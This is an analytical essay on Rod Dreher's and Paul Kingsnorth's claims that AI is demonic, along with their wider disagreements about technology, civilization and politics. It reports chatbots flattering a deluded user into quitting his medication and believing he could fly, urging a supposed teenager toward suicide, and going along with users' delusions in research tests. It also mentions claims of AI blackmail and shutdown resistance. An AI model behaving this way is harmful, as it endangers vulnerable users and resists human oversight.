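The second case did real harm. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a man named Torres, who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and, after a painful break-up, asked it whether we live in a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*. As *Are there really demons in the machine?* (Brown, 2025) retells it, the chatbot answered that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. It advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people. He followed this advice. The chatbot then assured him that he could fly from a high building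 if he believed it "architecturally" enough. This made him doubt the chatbot, which then admitted to lying and suggested that he contact the media.

Dreher discussed the story in his newsletter and compared AI to the head in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945). In the novel, a scientific institute keeps alive the severed head of a murderer named Alcasan, and the institute's leaders take orders from it. "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part," Dreher wrote, meaning an oracle that is really a portal for demons.

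The comparison is better than it first looks, because two of Lewis's characters understand the head differently. *A Head with No Body, a Mind with No Soul*, an essay on Lewis and AI, discusses them both. Filostrato, a physiologist, believes that his apparatus keeps Alcasan alive and talking. His colleague Frost knows that other beings are speaking through the head. Dreher in effect compares AI engineers to Filostrato. But readers of the novel know that Frost is right because Lewis tells them, and nobody is in a position to tell us whether other beings speak through ChatGPT.

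Brown, who writes for the Church Times, admits that the story has "a quality of malevolence" but attributes it to flattery. Companies design chatbots to please people and keep them talking, so a user becomes "a little Stalin" who never hears anything unwelcome. A man who hopes that his life is an illusion can then get very bad advice, mainly because the program agrees with him.

Research supports Brown on this. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which an imaginary user became steadily more deluded. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and they offered help or a warning in only about a third of the places that called for one. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports a cruder test, in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten popular chatbots. Several urged him to kill himself,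 and one suggested that he kill his parents too. Such replies come from a tendency to agree, even though they sound malicious, and companies can adjust that tendency. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had made the program too agreeable.

Users' stories about chatbots also resemble each other. Miles Klee, who covered spiritual delusions for Rolling Stone, described to KQED a man whose chatbot told him he was a kind of chosen one, and said that many others hear the same thing. These people were using a handful of similar products, trained on much the same writing, in which the hero very often turns out to be chosen. That could explain the resemblance, though a believer might take it as a sign of a single mind at work.

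The identity of the voice does vary, though, depending on what the user was hoping to find. The chatbot answered as a demon when the boy asked about spirits, and it offered Torres a way out of the Matrix after he asked about it. Hill also interviewed a lonely mother of two who asked ChatGPT to channel messages from a higher plane, as a Ouija board might, and it told her that guardians had arrived. Together, the three stories make role-playing the more likely explanation, though someone who heard only the first might well worry about demons.

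### Could a demon use the mechanism anyway?

Dreher can answer that a natural explanation of how a chatbot produces a sentence doesn't rule out a spirit's using it. Christians already think this way about possessed people, whose vocal cords work normally even when a demon is making them speak. The Ouija board also has a natural explanation, in which the players move the pointer through small muscle movements they aren't aware of. Dreher can accept that explanation and still advise people to leave the board alone. The reply is logically sound, but how much it supports his view depends on what the spirit is supposed to do.

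Suppose a demon changes a chatbot's words. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then uses a random number to pick one. Given the same conversation and the same random numbers, the same model will produce the same reply, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. So a company with complete records could rerun a suspicious conversation, and if the demon had interfered with the calculation, the second reply would differ from the first. A more careful demon could influence only the choice of random numbers, which a rerun wouldn't reveal, but it would then have to choose among replies the model might have given anyway.

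An older test comes from the Catholic Church, whose traditional rite of exorcism lists signs of possession that include speaking an unknown language and revealing hidden things. The first sign is useless for chatbots, because they learn dozens of languages in training. The second still works, because role-play would not easily explain a chatbot that repeatedly described the contents of sealed envelopes. Nothing of the kind happened to the boy or to Torres, and in Davidson's account the supposed demon had to ask the boy about himself.

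A believer can avoid these tests by saying that the demon doesn't change the words but affects the person who reads them. Or he can say, as Rose did of the UFOs, that demons change their appearance to suit whoever is looking, in which case the variety of the voices is part of the deception. Either version may be true, but if a chatbot used by a demon leaves exactly the same evidence as a chatbot with no demon, the boy's video and Torres's breakdown can't be evidence for the demon and can only illustrate a belief that Dreher holds on other grounds.

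### What other Christians make of it

Several Christian writers have openly accepted that bargain and place any demonic influence outside the software. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT*, published in the week after Hill's report, draws on St Augustine's account of pagan diviners, who looked for messages in the flight of birds. In his account, the birds' flight meant nothing, but the diviner's own desires misled him, and demons, seeing his mistake, encouraged it. The essay borrows Dreher's Ouija phrase but holds that ChatGPT has no mind or soul, and that it is "impossible to say" whether demons are involved in any given case. Either way, it advises Christians to watch where their attention goes and to treat AI as a tool with no authority over them.

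Gabrielle Thomas, who teaches early Christianity at Emory University, also draws on early Christian thinkers. In *Are AI chatbots actually demons in disguise?*, she compares chatbots with Augustine's demons because both create persuasive illusions. *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (Anglican Ink, 2025) compares reliance on AI with ordinary possession, in which one or more hostile intelligences take over a human body. People who hand their decisions to AI can lose control of their lives in a similar way, even if no hostile intelligence is involved. Torres fits this pattern well because he changed his medication and dropped his friends on instructions from outside, whoever or whatever gave them.

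A Christian blogger quoted in Roll to Disbelieve's *Evangelicals are scared of demons in AI chatbots* suspects that calling AI an actual demon is "a category mistake", but he thinks spiritual powers are "almost certainly" influencing both him and the technology when he uses it. A second blogger replied that the developers are sinners too, and open to Satan's temptation. On this view, the devil influences the people who make AI, as Christians would expect him to in any human business.

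Others are closer to Dreher's view. Addison Hodges Hart, an Orthodox writer, is most disturbed by the "personalities" of AI companions that have turned abusive. He doesn't dismiss the idea that spirits become involved, and he too mentions Ouija boards. Mere Orthodoxy's *Augustine, AI, and the Demon Heuristic* says it is plausible that there is something demonic in recent AI. It cites "petertodd", a username that drew strange and often sinister replies from early GPT models. The likely cause is that the models processed the name as a single word that rarely appeared in their training data, so they learned little about how to use it. This explains the strangeness of the replies better than their sinister tone. The essay also recalls that a founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was an occultist, though his occultism had no known effect on the rockets.

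Dreher's own position has become less clear. In *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile for The Atlantic, Worth (2026) wrote that Dreher often speaks of AI as a portal to the demonic, and Dreher told his readers that this was true. But Worth also sensed that the demonic was partly a metaphor for Dreher. Dreher at first thought this was wrong, since he absolutely believes in demons, but on a second reading he found it plausible. He wrote that AI "could be — could be — a vector for literal demons", and that if it isn't, people will still come to treat it as a kind of god or demon. The second claim is much easier to defend, and people like Torres already give it some support.

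Dreher makes both claims in the language of Christian tradition, about demons and fallen angels. Kingsnorth invokes Ahriman, but there is no sign that Dreher has adopted that idea. Dreher does sometimes trust what chatbots say. In the same post, he reprinted a viral list of AI systems' misdeeds, including blackmail and resistance to being shut down, and assured readers that every item was true because Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had confirmed it.

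## What have they said to each other, and where do they differ?

When Dreher interviewed Kingsnorth in County Galway for *Living in Wonder*, he said that the more control people gain over nature and their own lives, the less mysterious and enchanted the world seems to them. Kingsnorth agreed at first, but later in the conversation, which Dreher published in February 2023, he said, "We're not disenchanted these days." He argued that technology has enchanted us instead, and that it is "the wrong thing". In his view, awe at a computer is awe at ourselves, because people made it, unlike a rainforest. He compared owning a smartphone to being "elf-shot", after the Anglo-Saxon belief that elves fired arrows into people, who then wandered the woods without their memory.

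Kingsnorth traced AI to the Garden of Eden. He said God put humans there to tend the garden, but they tried to become gods instead, and are now trying to create new forms of life through AI and genetic engineering. Both men see medical treatment for gender dysphoria as part of the same story.

Kingsnorth called technological enchantment "closer to demonic enchantment" because Lucifer is in love with himself. People can repeat that mistake without Lucifer's help, so this account doesn't need a demon. Two months later, in "The Universal", Kingsnorth asked what other being might be inside the machine. That question is hard to reconcile with the earlier account, because if we are worshipping our own reflection, no other being has to be receiving the worship.

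### What Dreher took from Galway

Kingsnorth also told Dreher that the Reformation had been "enormously destructive", particularly in England. The reformers got rid of the monks, the Virgin Mary, the shrines and the holy wells, leaving a rational religion with little connection to the earth. Dreher summarized this criticism in *Living in Wonder*. Lincoln Brown, who interviewed Dreher for PJ Media in December 2024, said this short passage had brought the whole book together for him.

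Dreher answered more cautiously, accepting Kingsnorth's example but not all of his explanation. He called the Reformation a leap away from the truth, but he didn't want people to think he blamed it for disenchantment. He cited Michael Allen Gillespie's *The Theological Origins of Modernity* for the view that the important changes had happened inside Catholicism before Luther.

Kingsnorth's influence on Dreher's idea of enchantment is harder to judge. In Galway, Kingsnorth defined enchantment as "putting yourself in right relation to mystery". Dreher told Brown that he doesn't much like the word, and explained it in terms of God's presence and the meaning of created things. Both men say that God is everywhere present and fills all things, but the phrase comes from a common Orthodox prayer, so neither needed to learn it from the other.

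They appeared together again at Samford University on October 18, 2024, when Kingsnorth gave his talk "Resisting the Machine". He called smartphones "pocket rings of power", a reference to Tolkien. According to Embry, Dreher told the audience that Silicon Valley leaders admit they are frightened of AI but feel compelled to bring it into the world. Kingsnorth had made much the same point in "The Universal", and Dreher may have got it from him. Kingsnorth's event listing *Finding a Name for the Divine* announced a second conversation between them that weekend, about how they had discovered Christianity.

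There is good evidence for what Dreher said about the developers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared future AI to a country of 50 million geniuses, which a security adviser might call the worst threat in a century. In his February 2026 essay *Writers Against AI*, Kingsnorth points out that Amodei is building it. Kingsnorth also writes that these systems "will not be especially motivated to obey", but the passage he quotes from Amodei allows for anything from complete obedience to strange and alien motives. The developers' compulsion also has an ordinary explanation, since companies like Anthropic have long argued that if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on.

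### A door or a whole house?

Neither man seems to have criticized the other's view of spirits, so any difference can only be inferred from how each describes the danger. Dreher usually talks about particular contacts with spirits. He told Brown that people who take up witchcraft or use psychedelic drugs can make their souls "porous to some really dark entities", and he listed technology among the false paths to enchantment. In his account, a later act can close such an opening. Dreher was never a Freemason, but earlier generations of his family were, so his confessor, a trained exorcist, had him say prayers renouncing Freemasonry as a precaution.

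In Kingsnorth's view, nobody could renounce the Machine that way, because people live inside it. An accountant who uses a chatbot only to check invoices is probably safe on Dreher's account until she starts asking it for revelations, but on Kingsnorth's she is already helping to build the Machine. This is a difference of emphasis, since Kingsnorth also worries about individual chatbots that threaten people, and Dreher also fears that society as a whole will come to treat AI as a god.

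### Can anyone apply the brakes?

Dreher complained in Galway that whenever he suggests people in the past knew something we don't, somebody asks whether he wants to go back to premodern dentistry. He called it a false choice, since both he and Kingsnorth believe in God and go to the dentist. Kingsnorth agreed that there was no contradiction "as such", but said the real question was where to apply the brakes. He had concluded that nobody can, because a society never decides it has gone far enough.

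Dentistry is a harder case for Kingsnorth than his joke suggests, because he had just admitted that dentistry, spectacles and antibiotics are on the same spectrum as the technologies he fears. Dreher can accept fillings if his objection is to false gods, but Kingsnorth objects to the refusal of limits, so he needs a way to distinguish a filling from a brain implant.

Kingsnorth told Dreher he knew of no case in which people had stopped a technology "at scale". He said only small religious communities like the Amish could do it, and even they had conflicts. He gave the example of the atomic bomb, arguing that we went ahead with it and so won't stop with AI. His claim is too strong. Most of the world's governments have signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, though the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a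 person, although scientists have been able to clone sheep since 1996. Even nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in the open air and cut their combined stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. A better argument for Kingsnorth would be that nobody was making a fortune from human clones, while AI is useful to its buyers at every step.

Dreher has reached the same conclusion. In 2026 he wrote that "nothing is going to stop this," even if it turns out to be bad for us, and he thought everybody agreed.

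By the end of the year, some industry leaders were at least talking as if they disagreed. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that companies could easily game the measure OpenAI suggested.

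None of this had slowed AI progress by early December. On November 20, the research group METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kingsnorth's prediction has therefore held so far, though his reason for it looks weaker. He thought nobody would ever say "we've gone far enough", but the companies are now discussing where that point might be.

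Kingsnorth's prediction is odd, since he counts the belief that there is no alternative among the features of the Machine. People who believe that nothing can stop AI have little reason to vote for a law or support a treaty, which makes the prediction a bit more likely to come true.

### Raw and cooked barbarians

Kingsnorth thinks that individuals and small groups can refuse. His essay *Six Ways to Resist the Machine* (Plough, 2025) advises people to become indigenous (rooted in a place and its stories), build a new counterculture, construct monasteries (real or metaphorical), become barbarians, practise technological ascesis, and prepare to be crucified. By the last, he means accepting that a culture is dying and starting again from repentance.

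Kingsnorth takes his idea of the barbarians from the historian James C. Scott, who wrote about the hill peoples of Southeast Asia and southern China. Chinese officials called those who had submitted to the state "cooked" and those who stayed in the mountains "raw". Kingsnorth uses these words for two degrees of asceticism. The cooked ascetic goes on living in the world the Machine has built but sets limits and accepts the consequences, which may include losing a job. Kingsnorth has ruled out smartphones, QR codes, health passports, state-run digital currency and a chip in his brain, and he has never willingly used AI. The raw ascetic takes a hammer to the phone, sells the laptop, gives up the internet for good and joins other people who have done the same.

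Cooked ascesis works best with technologies that people can see. People know whether they own a smartphone, but it is much harder to tell whether AI chose their search results or wrote the article they are reading. Kingsnorth wonders whether he will even know when he is using AI. He thinks that people like him may one day have to go raw or be absorbed. For now he is still cooked, since he publishes his case against the internet on Substack.

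In *Writers Against AI*, Kingsnorth tried to turn private refusal into a campaign. Writers join by pledging not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support people whose work is entirely human-made. The campaign has no organization or funding, only some free logos. One author commented that they had asked their publisher, Search Press, to print a notice in their book that no AI was used, and that it then began offering such a notice to all its authors.

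Dreher, who has relied on Grok to check facts for his newsletter, would struggle with the first pledge. He doesn't live like a cooked barbarian either. In a passage Dreher reprinted from The Atlantic's profile of him, Worth recalls that Dreher's phone often lit up as they walked through Paris, and that Dreher published four columns of several thousand words each in five days.

Dreher advises people to pray and to look for God in the traditions of the church. He told Brown that arguments for Christianity don't work as well as they used to, and that beauty and holiness reach people first. He knew this from experience. At seventeen, as an agnostic tourist, he walked into Chartres Cathedral and felt certain that God was real and wanted him. Years later, an old priest in Baton Rouge wept while describing two miracles, and Dreher left wanting Christ more than he wanted himself.

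Dreher's and Kingsnorth's approaches overlap more than their habits do. Dreher said at Samford that enchantment requires repentance and sacrifice, and Kingsnorth intends his ascesis to bring people closer to God. But Kingsnorth thinks that giving something up can itself change how a person sees. He told Dreher that living without a smartphone does this, much as a forty-day fast changes a person's relationship with food, and that "you have to do it to realize that". If he is right, Dreher may be making prayer harder for himself, though neither man has said so.

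### "Heaven is a city"

Ten days after the Samford talk, Kingsnorth gave the annual Erasmus Lecture in New York. First Things' *The 2024 Erasmus Lecture* (2024) advertised it as a warning against "a deadly trap". The trap was the idea that the West can save itself by reviving Christianity to hold society together, whether or not Christianity is true. His main examples in the published text, First Things' *Against Christian Civilization*, are the writer Ayaan Hirsi Ali and the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Hirsi Ali presented her conversion partly as a defence against China, Russia, Islamism and "woke ideology", and Peterson made a film that told churches what to do but never mentioned Jesus.

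Most of Kingsnorth's critics would have agreed with him up to this point, but he went on to argue that Christianity is opposed to civilization itself. In Genesis, he notes, God makes humans as vegetarian gardeners, and farming, metalwork, murder and cities all come after the Fall. He says nobody could build a civilization on Christ's instructions to give everything away and take no thought for tomorrow. He thinks modern civilization runs on the seven deadly sins instead, with greed as the basis of its economy.

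Kingsnorth concedes that civilization has lengthened our lives, but only, he says, to the span hunter-gatherers already had. That is roughly true of hunter-gatherers who reached adulthood. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, 2007) found that they commonly lived to about seventy, but that around four in ten children died before fifteen.

The theologian Peter Leithart replied to Kingsnorth in First Things with *For Christian Civilization*. He too thinks that a civilization is dying and that the church shouldn't try to repair it. But he says Kingsnorth starts at Genesis 2 and misses Genesis 1, where God gives humans dominion over the earth before anyone has sinned. Leithart takes this to mean that labour, building and technology express the image of God in people. He also rejects Kingsnorth's view that Christians can't use political power, arguing that Christ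 sent his disciples to teach whole nations, including their rulers.

This disagreement affects what a Christian should think about AI. If God created people partly to make things, Christians have to ask which AI systems are worth making and how to govern them. But if civilization was a mistake from the first city onwards, AI is only its latest product, and Christians can do little except leave it.

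Kingsnorth answered his critics in an essay, "The Vagabond King", quoted in American Reformer's *Revealing the City of God*. Leithart had written to him that "Heaven is a city", and Kingsnorth confessed that the thought "makes my blood run cold". The reaction is honest but awkward for a Christian, since the Bible ends with a holy city coming down from heaven. He also distinguished between culture, which grows from the bottom up, and civilization, which rulers build from the top down by force. He wants Christian cultures and thinks they can exist, if only imperfectly and for a time.

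American Reformer objects that a garden is already ordered and cultivated, and that cities aren't sinful just because they came after sin. Another critic, in Patheos' *Paul Kingsnorth's Erasmus Lecture, Revisited* (2025), shares Kingsnorth's dislike of imposing a Christian order on society but can't see where the great cathedrals fit. Kingsnorth's distinction doesn't help much with those, because a cathedral needs both devotion from below and money and organization from above. The monks he praises in Plough raise a similar problem, because they saved the Gospels and the craft of writing, which people first developed in cities.

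Dreher seems not to have answered the lecture in public, so his position here is inferred from other things he has said. He would probably accept its first half, since he thinks Christianity is true and in *The Benedict Option* had already given up on winning back the culture. The second half would be difficult for him. Kingsnorth told his audience that defending the West is "idol worship", while Dreher began his return to God in the cathedral at Chartres, which he calls one of the great churches of Western civilization. When Worth wrote that Dreher wants America to turn back towards premodern Christian Europe, Dreher basically agreed, but added that anyone who believes in free speech, democracy and religious liberty can't be entirely against the Enlightenment.

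### Capitalism, Vance and Budapest

A small exchange in Galway shows how differently the two men think about politics. Kingsnorth had been describing transhumanists who want to abolish death and create heaven on earth. "That's what the Bolsheviks tried to do," said Dreher, who had written a book about Christians under communism. Kingsnorth agreed, but said this utopia was different because it combined advanced technology and progressive ideology with global capitalism.

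Dreher's comparison makes AI look like a new version of an old left-wing threat, whereas Kingsnorth also blames the market. Kingsnorth wrote in *Writers Against AI* that "capitalism has no mercy, even for its own satraps", and that newspapers had not worried about jobs when the blacksmiths went out of business. He also has a personal grievance, because Anthropic pirated four of his novels and other books. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors and publishers. Religion & Liberty Online's *Rage Against the Machine. Or Don’t* describes Kingsnorth's critique as both too radical and too reactionary for any political camp.

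Dreher belongs to a political camp, though he plays down his place in it. He lives in Budapest, and Linker (2026), in *Rod Dreher's Exile*, says he was a director at the Danube Institute, a think tank there, in July 2025. Dreher says he has met Viktor Orbán, the nationalist who was prime minister when Dreher moved to Hungary, only four or five times in five years, always socially, and takes no orders from him. He is also a friend of JD Vance, the American vice president. People urged Dreher to move to Washington after the 2024 election, but he told Worth that he is more useful to Vance at a distance and isn't looking for a political messiah.

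Kingsnorth doesn't appear to have criticized these ties, and Dreher doesn't appear to have defended capitalism against him. Dreher thinks AI could be a vector for demons, and he knows Vance, one of the few people in the world with the power to slow it down. But Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Dreher may have raised the matter with him privately, but in his newsletter he has told readers that nothing will work.
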